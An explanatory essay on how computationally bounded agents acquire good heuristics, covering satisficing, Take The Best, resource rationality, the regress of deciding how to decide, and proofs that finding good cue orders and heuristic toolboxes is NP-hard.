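# How agents with limited computing power find good heuristics

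## What a heuristic is and what finding a good one involves

A heuristic is a way of making a decision or solving a problem without using all the relevant information or computation, so it does not guarantee the best answer. A shopper uses one when she buys the brand she recognises, and a chess program uses one when it looks six moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists all study heuristics because every real agent (a person, an animal, a firm, a program) is a bounded agent, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computing steps, and using them on one problem leaves less for others.

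Even a task that sounds simple can exceed an agent's computing power. Suppose a person wants to make sure that her beliefs don't contradict one another. If she has 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2^140 ways of marking them true or false, about 1.4 × 10^42. A very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check every combination, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which credits the example to the philosopher Christopher Cherniak.

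An agent with limited computing power needs heuristics. Theorists have written a great deal about which heuristics would work well for it, but less about how it acquires them. Searching for a good heuristic also takes time and computation, which the agent has little of.

### Simon's bounded agent

Much of the modern work goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected to the "economic man" of standard theory, who can attach a payoff to every possible outcome and work out which alternative has the highest expected payoff. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of choice for an organism with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. (The term "bounded rationality" came two years later, in his book *Models of Man*, as Competition Policy International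 notes in introducing a reprint of the paper.)

Simon's main simplification was to reduce the scale of payoffs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, a person selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this price, which Simon called the aspiration level. He later called this way of choosing "satisficing", a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing".

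Such a procedure can reduce the search enormously. Simon tried one on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations, and he needed to consider fewer than 100 in each position. This is one person's rough estimate from two positions, and it indicates the scale of the reduction but not the quality of the moves.

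The seller's $15,000 threshold is her aspiration level, which, according to Simon, rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they aren't. In an appendix, he also worked out the best price to hold out for on any given day, which is what the seller can expect to get if the house stays unsold that day and she sets her later prices optimally. To compute it, she needs nearly complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon suggested that a seller without that information starts high, watches what offers come in and adjusts. She is then using one procedure to accept or reject offers and another to set the threshold for the first, and the second is a small example of an agent finding its own heuristic.

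### Take The Best

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, described a heuristic that has become a standard example in the field. Take The Best answers questions of the form "which of these two is larger?" from yes/no cues. Their test case was the population of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Here are three of their nine cues for one pair:

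| Cue | Validity | Cologne | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the city once an exposition site? | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Does it have a soccer team in the major league? | 0.87 | yes | no |
| Is it a state capital? | 0.77 | no | yes |

A cue's validity measures how reliable it is. For example, among all pairs of cities in which only one has a major-league team, the city with the team is larger in 87%.

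Now suppose a person has heard of both cities. (If she had heard of only one, she would name that one and stop.) She starts with the most valid cue. Both cities were exposition sites, so it doesn't help, and she moves to the next. Cologne has a team and Düsseldorf doesn't, so she answers Cologne without checking the third cue, which points the other way. If she had run out of cues, she would have guessed.

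Her answer is right. In the data, Cologne has 953,551 people and the other city has 575,794. Someone who counted the yeses would have found two for each city and had to guess. Adding up the validities would have given 1.78 against 1.68, which also favours Cologne, but would have required looking up one more cue.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on every pair of cities. On average, Take The Best was right 65.8% of the time, and multiple regression, a standard statistical method for weighting cues, was right 65.7% of the time. Take The Best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible cue values per question.

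This is an impressive result, but the simulated person needs to know the order of the cues before she can begin, and the experimenters supplied it. They calculated the validities from the same 83 cities they then used for the test. (Regression got its weights on similarly generous terms, so the comparison wasn't unfair to it.) A version called Minimalist, which tries the cues in random order, was right 64.7% of the time. Knowing the order therefore added about one percentage point to accuracy on average, and about four when the person knew every fact about every city. If the order by validity is close to the best one, that's the most that searching the 362,880 possible orders of nine cues could be expected to add over picking one at random.

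The numbers would be different in other environments. *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) lists properties of an environment that affect how well simple strategies do, including how predictable it is, how much data the agent has, and how much the cues overlap.

### What makes one heuristic better than another

Let *H* be the set of procedures that an agent can run, and let *E* be its environment, meaning the kinds of problem it meets and how often it meets each. The best heuristic *h\** is then the member of *H* that maximises

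**expected payoff of *h* in *E* − expected cost of running *h* in *E***

Averaging over *E* matters because any procedure can get lucky once. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) makes this point in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, where he argues that one should assess a procedure over an environment of similar problems. He also gives reasons why a heuristic may be the rational choice, and they affect different parts of the formula. A heuristic may be nearly as accurate as a thorough method and need much less computation, which affects the term for computation. The thorough method may be beyond the agent's abilities, in which case it isn't in *H*. And sometimes the heuristic is more accurate, because a complex rule can fit accidents in the data it learned from, so the heuristic is the better choice even if computation isn't counted.

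In computer science, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a stricter version of the same idea. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a particular machine and set of environments if no other program that can run on that machine has a higher expected utility in those environments. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, always takes the best action given what it has perceived. Usually no program can do that, because the next event arrives before the computation finishes.

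Under this definition, thinking time counts against a program because of what happens in the world while it thinks. Russell and Subramanian use an example with three procedures: one of quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, one of quality 0.5 that takes 5, and one of quality 0.7 that takes 7. Which is best to run on its own?

- With a hard deadline at 6 seconds, it's the 5-second procedure, the best of those that finish.
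- If each second costs 0.05, it's the 7-second one, which nets 0.35 against 0.25.
- If the deadline falls at random somewhere in the first 10 seconds, the 5-second procedure is ahead again. It has a 50% chance of finishing and so is worth 0.25, while the 7-second one has a 30% chance and is worth 0.21.

The procedures are the same each time. Only the environment has changed.

*Resource rationality* applies this idea to people. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* defines the resource-rational heuristic for a given brain and environment as the one with the highest expected utility minus expected cost, among those the brain can execute. The cost is what the person gives up by committing her time and mental resources while the heuristic runs. Resource rationality therefore subtracts the cost of thinking explicitly, whereas bounded optimality counts only the utility of what happens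 in the environment. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turns the definition into a method for modelling the mind. The modeller assumes which algorithms the brain could run and what they cost, derives the best one, and tests whether people's behaviour matches it.

Neither definition counts the work of finding *h*. Russell and Subramanian score a program only on how well it does once it is running. They give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. Eight megabytes is 2^26 bits, so the machine can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score, but Russell and Subramanian cannot yet say which.

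An agent that has to do its own searching can't ignore that cost. If it has *N* decisions ahead of it, a search is worth making when

***N* × (improvement per decision) > cost of the search**

Dividing the computation spent on a search across later uses of the heuristic it finds is called amortisation. The same search can therefore be sensible for an agent that will face a problem ten thousand times and wasteful for one that will face it twice.

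### What it costs to find out

An invented example shows how much looking up cues can reduce an agent's score. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns none, and each cue lookup subtracts 0.3 points. The agent has two procedures. One is a heuristic in the style of Take The Best, which is right 80% of the time and looks up 1.5 cues on average. The other weighs all three cues and is right 83% of the time.

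- Heuristic: 0.80 × 10 − 1.5 × 0.3 = **7.55**
- Weighing all three cues: 0.83 × 10 − 3 × 0.3 = **7.40**

The heuristic is better by 0.15 points per decision. But the agent doesn't know the 80% and 83% figures, so it has to estimate them by trying the procedures out.

Suppose an agent is comparing two procedures whose true success rates are 0.80 and 0.83. If it tries each one *n* times on independent problems, the standard error of the difference between the two observed success rates is √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / *n*), or about √(0.301 / *n*). The true gap of 0.03 equals two standard errors when *n* is about 1,300 trials of each procedure.

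If these are practice trials that earn no points, the agent loses about 1,750 points on cue lookups alone. If it would otherwise have weighed all three cues forever, it gains 0.15 points per decision by switching to the better procedure, so it needs nearly 12,000 further decisions to break even. If the trials earn points like ordinary decisions, the agent loses only 0.15 points each time it uses the worse procedure, or about 200 points in all.

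Even 1,300 trials aren't enough for the agent to choose well, because they only show which procedure is more accurate, and here the more accurate one is the wrong choice. The heuristic saves 0.45 points in lookups, which is worth 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, so the agent needs to know whether the accuracy gap is smaller than that. Telling a gap of 3 points from a gap of 4.5 to the same standard takes four times as many trials, about 5,400 of each procedure.

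The agent can reduce the number of trials by running both procedures on the same problems, where they will mostly agree. If one is right and the other wrong on only 10% of problems, about 440 shared problems are enough for the first comparison, instead of 1,300 separate ones for each procedure. The agent can also stop early, which is often sensible because halving the gap between two procedures quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart but only halves the loss from picking the wrong one. At some point, another trial takes more computing power than the likely improvement in the choice is worth. Researchers call this comparison the value of computation.

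### Selecting, tuning and inventing

So far the agent already had both procedures and only needed to choose between them, a problem called strategy selection. Psychologists often picture the mind as a toolbox, which consists of a set of heuristics and a rule for picking one in each situation. The selection problem is how to get a good rule.

Tuning starts from one procedure and adjusts part of it, such as the order of the cues in Take The Best or the seller's asking price. The remaining case is invention, or strategy discovery, in which the agent ends up with a procedure it didn't have before. Lieder treats discovery separately from selection and reports an algorithm that produced a previously unknown heuristic, a satisficing variant of Take The Best.

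In theory, tuning a heuristic is just selection from a longer list if *H* contains every possible cue order, and so is inventing one if *H* contains every program the machine can run. Bounded optimality treats the problem this way. In practice, an agent can try five procedures one by one but not 2^(2^26) programs, so it needs a way to generate candidates worth trying.

Any search for a heuristic therefore has four parts:

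- **The space of candidates**: everything the search could in principle return.
- **The generator**: whatever produces the next candidate to try.
- **The evaluator**: whatever scores a candidate, such as payoffs in the world, a test set, a simulator or a judge.
- **The stopping rule**: whatever ends the search.

Simon's house seller has all of these components. Her space is the set of possible asking prices, and her generator is her habit of starting high and then adjusting. Her evaluator is the offers she receives. She stops when she sells, and what she has learned about setting a price is of no further use unless she has another house to sell.

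In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. It has to learn by trial and error because nobody shows it the correct action, and the reward for good behaviour may arrive only many steps later. When the actions are heuristics or single steps of thinking, the rewards serve as the evaluator and also make the generator more likely to produce candidates like those that were rewarded before.

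## The regress of deciding how to decide

An agent searching for a heuristic must decide which candidates to try, how to score them and when to stop. It can make these decisions well or badly, so it seems to need a good method for making them, a good method for choosing that method, and so on. This regress problem threatens any theory that says a bounded agent should use the best procedure available, because finding the best one can be harder than making the original decision.

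Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, builds the regress from an everyday case, a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The plain choice among amounts is problem D₀. But she'll probably reach an amount by thinking about it, and thinking has a cost, so a fuller description of her situation, D₁, adds the procedures she could use. She could also think about which procedure to use, which gives D₂. With some invented examples, the levels look like this:

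| Problem | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D₀ | Amounts to save | Save $6,000 |
| D₁ | Procedures for choosing an amount | Save a tenth of income, or spend a weekend on a spreadsheet |
| D₂ | Ways of selecting a procedure | Test both procedures on last year's figures |
| D₃ | Ways of choosing a way of selecting | Ask a friend whether such tests are worth doing |

One difficulty is that no level seems to be the problem she really faces. We moved from D₀ to D₁ because D₀ left out something she could do, but D₁ and every level after it also leave something out. If nobody can say which problem she faces, it's hard to say what it would be rational for her to do.

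The other difficulty is that the effort needed to solve each problem rises rapidly with the level, while the benefit of the extra detail soon shrinks, as Thorstad points out. An hour spent comparing savings methods may be worthwhile, but an hour spent comparing ways of comparing them probably won't be. This difficulty would remain even if a mathematician proved that the hierarchy has a well-defined end, because the saver wouldn't have time to reach it.

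### Following the hierarchy to its end

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Lipman (1991) asked which problem the agent faces. In his example, an agent gets $100 for one action and *f*(1) dollars for another, where *f*(1) might be 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it isn't. This definition gives the agent all the information that determines the better action, but she still doesn't know which action it is.

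Lipman treats the unknown value as if it depended on the state of the world. Computing is then like making an observation that rules out some states, including some that were logically impossible all along without the agent knowing it. She can now choose to compute *f*(1), or, if she doesn't know whether her calculator can compute it, to buy a book of algorithms first. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, which leads to further options for reducing it.

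Does this ever close? Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the set of options she has once every way of reducing that uncertainty is included. Lipman wanted a set for which

**O = D(U(O))**

Such a set is called a fixed point. It already contains every way of thinking further about the options in it.

Pooling all the finite levels D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on doesn't generally produce a fixed point, meaning a set that further extension leaves unchanged. A procedure that does a computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then one about level 1, and so on without end draws on every level, so it doesn't belong to any of them and the pool leaves it out. Lipman treats the pool as a new level and keeps extending it, using the transfinite ordinals, which are numbers for steps that come after all the finite ones. He caps how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty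 one computation can depend on, and there is also a limit to how many different sequences of results one procedure can generate. The extension therefore eventually reaches a stage so high that no single procedure can draw on levels all the way up to it. The set at that stage is the fixed point, because extending it adds nothing.

Some agents don't need the transfinite part. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and bears on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and if the number of steps has a finite bound. A person or a computer with a deadline plausibly meets all three conditions.

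Lipman's proof shows that an economist can consistently model a bounded agent as choosing the option she thinks best, provided the model includes all her ways of thinking further. The proof is much less useful to the agent. Lipman says that the modeller, not the agent, climbs the hierarchy, and that his proof gives no method for constructing the fixed point. He also takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. If she is mistakenly sure that *f*(1) is 0, she takes the $100, and this choice is optimal in the model.

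### Whether the levels ever agree

The saver could ignore the higher levels if they all led to the same recommendation. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls a regress harmless when the recommendation stops changing after some level. He gives a simple model in which the recommendation usually keeps changing.

A firm has to choose how much to produce, and the best output depends on the wage. It employs programmers to work out the answer and pays them that same wage. At the first level, the firm looks for the rule that maximises profit, ignoring what the programmers cost. At the second, it looks for the best rule with that cost included. But solving the second problem also takes programming, which is only counted at the third level, because each level leaves out the cost of solving its own problem.

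Mongin assumes that a rule takes more resources to run when it includes more distinct decisions. Using invented numbers, suppose the wage is either $10 or $20 an hour, and the best output is 100 units at the lower wage and 60 at the higher.

- **Level 1:** make 100 units at $10 and 60 at $20. This rule includes two decisions.
- **Level 2:** at $10, adopt the rule "always make 100"; at $20, adopt "always make 60". Each of these includes only one decision, so each is cheaper than the level 1 rule.
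- **Level 3:** the level 2 rule also distinguishes two cases, so it's cheaper to replace it with a constant rule for each wage, and so on.

Under this assumption, the regress can converge only if the best output is the same at every wage. Thorstad cites the model as a case where higher levels lead to the same act, but adds in a note that it has a solution only for constant procedures, which are usually irrational because they ignore the evidence.

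If the cost of a rule depends only on its number of decisions, though, the firm in the example makes 100 units at $10 whichever level it consults, and only the rule changes. Someone still has to look at the wage and work out the right output, and the firm saves money at each level by leaving that work to the level above. The firm could stop at level 1 if it only wanted to know how much to produce, but a search for the best way to work that out would never end.

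Mongin acknowledges that the result depends on the same wage affecting costs at every level, and he calls his case against optimisation an argument rather than an impossibility theorem. The result still shows that an agent can't assume the higher levels will agree.

### Stopping partway

According to Thorstad, the social theorist Jon Elster thought someone like the saver could stop the regress by deciding at some level to deliberate no further, and to act by satisficing. Thorstad replies that satisficing needs an aspiration level, a way of adjusting it and an order in which to look at the options, and that people often deliberate about all of these, so the regress continues.

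A more careful version would have her keep thinking while another round is clearly better than acting now, and otherwise act. She doesn't have to find the perfect stopping point. If she has compared two savings methods and sees no obvious gain in looking at another, she can go ahead and save.

This is sensible advice, but she needs a way to tell whether another round would be clearly better. If she has to work it out, she has already begun another round. If she relies on her impression, she stops deliberating because of something that may be wrong. A person who never notices the benefits of further thought would stop immediately every time and still pass the test.

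### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own answer also deals with a second puzzle, which he calls rational irrationality. A traveller looking for a conference hotel satisfices by taking the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely acceptable one near the top of her price range. Satisficing may have been a reasonable way to search, but she had more reason to book the $100 room. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox, writing in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it's worth.

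Many theorists avoid the paradox by counting an act as rational if the procedure that produced it was rational. Simon, for example, called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, booking the worse room was rational because satisficing was. One can apply the same idea to the regress. If the best option at Lipman's fixed point is to satisfice, then satisficing is rational, and so is any act that results from it.

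Thorstad objects that this forces the same verdict on things that deserve different ones. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. They seem to get 10 cents by reading "$1 more than the ball" as "$1".

The person's answer and reasoning are both wrong, but the way she monitors her reasoning may still be sound, even though she accepted the quick answer. Suppose she loses 1 point for each check and 10 for each wrong answer, and 5% of her quick answers are wrong. She then loses 1 point per question if she checks every answer, and 0.5 on average if she checks none. A person with a good policy will therefore make some mistakes that a check would have caught.

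Thorstad cites evidence that people monitor themselves reasonably well. They take longer over such problems, and feel less sure, than over versions without a tempting wrong answer. They also tend not to make the substitution when the numbers are different. This doesn't settle whether the monitoring was rational, since someone who feels unsure and still doesn't take ten seconds to check may be responding badly to her own doubt. But his objection only requires that bad reasoning sometimes gets past good monitoring, which is hard to deny. In those cases, if rational monitoring were enough to make an answer rational, "10 cents" would be a rational answer.

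So he judges each level separately. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and a procedure is rational if no other procedure does, counting the time and effort that thinking takes. The saver faces D₀, D₁, D₂ and perhaps a few more problems, each with its own solution, and she doesn't need a single solution to all of them. On many views, people can't deliberate at much higher levels, and if they can, the best option there may be to do nothing.

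A critic could reply that these verdicts can't guide the traveller, because she couldn't have acted on both. The $100 room was the rational one to book and satisficing was the rational way to look, but satisficing led her to the other room. Mongin calls the missing property "reflective coherence". A principle has it when it leads to the same conclusion whether one applies it only to the circumstances or also to the way one applied it. Maximising at every level separately doesn't guarantee reflective coherence.

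Thorstad can answer that he is proposing standards for judging choices rather than procedures for making them, and a standard can be correct even if trying to follow it directly would be a mistake. This keeps his view consistent, but it doesn't explain how the saver comes to meet the standard at any level. And if she faces only a few levels because she can't think about the rest, that is a fact about people, not rationality.

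### Where the regress ends

The regress depends on the assumption that an agent has to choose every procedure it uses. No real agent does this. Each deliberation takes some minimum amount of time, so at any moment an agent has completed only finitely many. The agent can't have chosen the procedure it used in the first one by deliberating, so that procedure must have come from a process the agent didn't choose, such as a habit, a learning rule or an inherited disposition.

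The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in 1949, in a passage that Mongin quotes. If acting intelligently always required intelligent planning first, the planning would require planning too, so Ryle concluded that the theory was absurd. Mongin replies that an infinite regress isn't absurd in itself, since game theorists routinely assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever. That reply is good when all the facts can hold at once, but deliberations that have to happen one after another take time. Mongin suggests that the stages might get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, as in a converging series, but neither a brain nor a processor can speed up without limit.

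Suppose the saver puts away the same amount as last year unless the figure makes her uneasy, in which case she asks her sister. She never decided that unease should be the signal to ask for help. Thorstad mentions an increasingly popular view that people manage their thinking largely through the feelings it produces, without forming beliefs about their own reasoning. When a feeling of error makes someone check her work, the feeling determines which procedure she uses, and she doesn't need to decide to consult the feeling.

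This stops the regress, but it doesn't show that the process selects well. Mongin describes routines in which the agent optimises up to some level and always keeps its current rule above that level. These routines end the regress, but he notes that they may be "grossly inefficient". The rule "use the first method that comes to mind" also ends it. The saver's habit may have worked while her income was steady and may serve her badly once she loses her job, but it stops her deliberating in both cases.

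A habit or learning rule can select procedures badly even if it was itself produced by learning or evolution. Learning favours what worked and evolution removes what failed badly, but each is also a search, with its own candidates and its own evaluator, and can return a poor result. Lipman observes that evolutionary models also have to start from assumptions about behaviour. Testing whether a habit or learning rule selects well requires measuring the payoff of the procedures it selects in the agent's environment and subtracting a penalty for the computation used to select and run them. A researcher can do this for an agent that has never considered the question. The agent can sometimes do it too, and replace a habit that has worked badly, but it has to start from the procedures it already has.

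## How hard it is to find a good set of heuristics

A habit or learning rule can stop the regress, but the agent still has to find good procedures among a huge number of possible ones. Just putting ten cues in order allows about 3.6 million possibilities, and 20 cues allow about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that tests a million orders per second would take about four seconds to test every order of ten cues and about 77,000 years to test every order of 20.

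A large space can be easy to search. Twenty books can be arranged in 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but a librarian can alphabetise them in a few minutes because she can compare any two without thinking about the other 18. Take The Best ranks cues by validity, which is just as easy, but that order isn't always the most accurate one.

### Finding the best order of cues

Here is an invented example with three cues and ten questions.

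| Cue | Right on questions | Wrong on questions | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 1.00 |
| B | 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 0.75 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2 | 0.60 |

If an agent checks the cues in order of validity, A decides questions 1 to 4, B decides questions 7 to 10 but gets question 7 wrong, and C decides questions 5 and 6, which gives nine right answers out of ten. The order A, C, B gets all ten right, because C's mistakes are on questions that A has already decided. A cue's usefulness depends on which cues come before it, so an agent can't rank the cues one at a time.

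Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that finding the best order in which to check cues is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Exact Cover by 3-Sets is another member of the family. Suppose a host has 30 guests, ten tables of three, and a list of 60 groups of three people who get along. She wants to know whether she can pick ten groups so that every guest has exactly one seat. She can check a proposed seating plan in a minute, but to find one that works, she may have to go through a large share of the 75 billion ways of picking ten groups from 60.

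Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if its running time grows as a polynomial in the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 60, a method that runs for *n*³ steps takes 216,000 steps, and one that runs for 2^*n* steps takes about 1.2 × 10^18. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem. This assumption, written P ≠ NP, is unproven, and the hardness results in this section depend on it.

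Even finding an order that is nearly the best, which might be enough for an agent, is hard. Schmitt and Martignon also showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the optimum. For example, no such method can guarantee at most twice as many mistakes as the best order, or even at most a hundred times as many.

They did find a simple greedy method with a weaker guarantee. At each step, it takes the cue that does best on the questions still undecided. In the worst case, it makes the minimum number of mistakes multiplied by a factor proportional to the number of cues. But if some order gets every question right, the greedy method always finds one, and ranking by validity doesn't always do this. In the example, the greedy method puts C before B. With 20 cues, it scores cues at most 210 times, since it scores all 20, then the remaining 19, and so on.

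The limit on approximation also depends on the exact problem. *Randomized Algorithms*, a later paper on choosing between alternatives by considering one attribute at a time, reports that the limit extends only partly to a narrower version in which every alternative has the same number of attribute levels. That version is still NP-hard.

### What a toolbox has to do

Ordering cues improves a single heuristic, but an agent with a toolbox has several. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, defined the problem of finding a good toolbox precisely enough to prove things about it. Their definition has these parts:

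- **Events** are facts that may or may not hold, such as "this person is smiling".
- A **situation** is a combination of present and absent events.
- In each situation, some of the available **actions** are satisfactory and the rest aren't.
- A **fast-and-frugal tree** is an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action. The agent goes down the list and takes the action paired with the first cue that holds. If no cue holds, it takes a default action.
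- The **selector** is another tree of this kind, with heuristics in place of actions.

A toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. The problem is to find a toolbox whose ecological rationality reaches a given threshold, with limits on the number of heuristics and the number of cues in each.

For example, suppose a person's selector asks "Is this about a tennis match?" If it is, her tennis heuristic backs a famous player if there is one and otherwise declines to bet. If it isn't, her trust heuristic trusts people who smile and refuses everyone else. She meets four situations:

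| Situation | Satisfactory action | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Match with one famous player | Back the famous player | Backs the famous player |
| Match between unknown players | Don't bet | Doesn't bet |
| Smiling stranger offers directions | Trust | Trusts |
| Smiling stranger asks for her savings | Refuse | Trusts |

Her toolbox scores 0.75. If she instead based the trust heuristic on whether he wants money, refusing if he does and trusting him if he doesn't, the toolbox would score 1 with the same number of cues. Either version takes seconds to use, but it is hard to find out which cue belongs in the heuristic.

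Many of the heuristics that psychologists have proposed can be written as fast-and-frugal trees. In the master's thesis *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, Sweers (2015) went through a list of ten and found that eight fit the format, including Take The Best and satisficing. One exception is tallying, which needs a running total because it adds up the evidence for each option.

The number of possible toolboxes grows very quickly. According to Rich and colleagues, an environment with 40 events and ten actions allows 6.0 × 10^86 toolboxes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

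### Why the toolbox problem is hard

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, which is a fast way to translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. If the new problem had a fast method, people could also solve the old one quickly by translating it, running the method and translating the answer back.

The seating problem gives a simple illustration. Suppose six guests need two tables, and only these groups get along:

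- Group 1: Ann, Ben, Cal
- Group 2: Ann, Dee, Eve
- Group 3: Ben, Cal, Fay
- Group 4: Cal, Dee, Eve

We can turn this into a toolbox problem by treating each guest as a situation. Each group becomes both an event that is present in its three members' situations and an action that is satisfactory in them. The task is to find a toolbox with one heuristic and one cue that is right in all six situations.

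A heuristic with one cue has two actions, one paired with the cue and one as the default. Each action is right in three situations, so together they cover all six only if their groups don't overlap. The solution is "if event 2 is present, take action 2; otherwise, take action 3". This also gives the seating plan, with Ann, Dee and Eve at one table and Ben, Cal and Fay at the other. The same translation works for 30 guests and ten actions. A fast method for finding toolboxes would therefore also find seating plans fast.

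This version requires a perfect toolbox, but a lower threshold can be just as hard to reach. If six more situations are added, each with its own event and its own satisfactory action, and the threshold is lowered to 50%, the heuristic has to be right in six of the 12 situations, still with only two actions. An action for one of the added situations is right only in that situation, so the heuristic can't reach six unless it solves the original seating problem. With 54 added situations, a threshold of 10% is equally hard to reach.

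Sweers used this kind of padding with a different puzzle, Dominating Set, which asks for a small set of points in a network such that every other point is next to one of them. In the worked example, the network has seven points, and three are enough. The translation produces 14 situations, and a heuristic with three actions can be right in seven of them only if its actions correspond to a solution of the puzzle. Rich and colleagues also reduced from Dominating Set, and state the result for any fixed threshold above zero.

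The padding argument shows that 10% is hard to reach in some environments where no toolbox of the permitted size does better than 10%. Reaching 10% might still be easy in environments where a short toolbox could get 90%.

### Assumptions that might make it easier

Finding a good toolbox is intractable even when one is guaranteed to exist, a case Rich and colleagues considered. Suppose a fast method worked whenever the guarantee held. A researcher could run it on any environment and quickly check the toolbox it returned. If the toolbox passed, a good one exists. If the method returned a bad toolbox, or nothing usable, no good one exists, because the method would have found it. The method would therefore also solve the original problem, which comes without the guarantee.

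They also considered whether toolboxes might have evolved along with their environment, with a small repair after each small change. Repairing a toolbox after a single change is intractable as well, even with a guarantee that a good toolbox exists at each stage. If every repair were fast, a researcher could start with an almost empty environment, add one event, action or situation at a time, and repair the toolbox after each addition. After a manageable number of repairs, she would have solved the full problem, which is intractable.

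A change to one situation can force an agent to rework its whole toolbox. Suppose a guard lets in everyone with a badge and turns everyone else away. This one cue is enough because all the staff wear badges. Then a former employee, who has no other distinguishing feature, turns up with her old badge. The guard can no longer rely on badges and needs a short list of other cues that covers all the staff. Finding that list is a covering problem like Dominating Set, and Sweers used a construction of this kind to prove that finding a toolbox is hard when it must be perfect.

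The problem also stays hard when the toolbox is simplified to a single heuristic, or to many heuristics that each always take one fixed action, so that the selector alone determines what the agent does. Rich and colleagues also report that the problem stays NP-hard with only two actions, exactly one of which is satisfactory in each situation. This can only apply to thresholds above 50%, because an agent that always takes whichever action is more often satisfactory is right at least half the time.

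Some restrictions do help. Sweers looked for features of the problem that limit how fast the running time grows. If such a feature is small, the time grows only polynomially with everything else. Suppose a method takes 2^*k* × *n*² steps, where *k* is the size of the feature, on a machine that does 10,000 steps per second. With *n* = 100, it needs 4 seconds if *k* is 2, 17 minutes if *k* is 10, and about a year if *k* is 25.

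Finding a toolbox is tractable in this sense if the environment has few cues and few actions. It is also tractable with many cues if they fall into a few groups whose members always agree, since the agent needs only one cue from each group. The total number of actions can be large as long as only a few are satisfactory in any situation.

Sweers's method is practical only for tiny environments, because it tries every toolbox. Sweers's upper bound on the number of possible heuristics is (2*c*)^(*c*+1) × *a*^(*c*+2) for *c* cues and *a* actions. With three actions, the bound is about 2.2 billion for five cues and 1.1 × 10^20 for ten. A better method might need much less computation.

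Real environments may not meet the conditions anyway. Sweers notes that the front page of a newspaper contains over a hundred yes/no facts, and that cues often overlap without agreeing perfectly. It's more plausible that only a few actions are satisfactory at a time. For example, someone hungry on a hot day might be content with a salad or an ice cream and little else.

Limiting the size of the toolbox doesn't make the problem tractable in Sweers's sense, but it does reduce the work. Suppose there are 100 cues and ten actions, and each cue tests only whether an event is present. There are then about 10^10 heuristics with three cues and 10^19 with six. A computer could try all of the three-cue heuristics, but each extra cue multiplies the number of possible heuristics by 1,000.

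### Moving the work to another level

A toolbox can be easy to use but hard to find, so an agent might do better with another design. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) compared four designs by how hard it would be for evolution to produce a version of each that does well enough in a given environment.

| Design | How the agent decides | Finding a good version | Running it |
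|---|---|---|---|
| Toolbox | Simple heuristics and a selector | Intractable | Tractable |
| Modular mind | Many specialised modules, each using little information | Intractable | Tractable |
| Resource-rational agent | A heuristic that trades off quality against computing cost | Intractable | Tractable |
| Classical maximiser | Compares all actions and takes the one with the highest expected utility | Tractable | Intractable |

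They proved the first three results by reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. The result for the maximiser holds because one short program can list every combination of action and possible situation, work out the values and pick the best action. The program is the same in every environment, so evolution only needs to supply it once. The agent then has to do all the computation each time it makes a decision, and in a complex situation it won't finish.

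This comparison is slightly less favourable to the maximiser than it looks, because the proof takes as given the agent's perception of its situation and a way of scoring actions. A real maximiser would also need to learn how likely each outcome is, which may itself be difficult.

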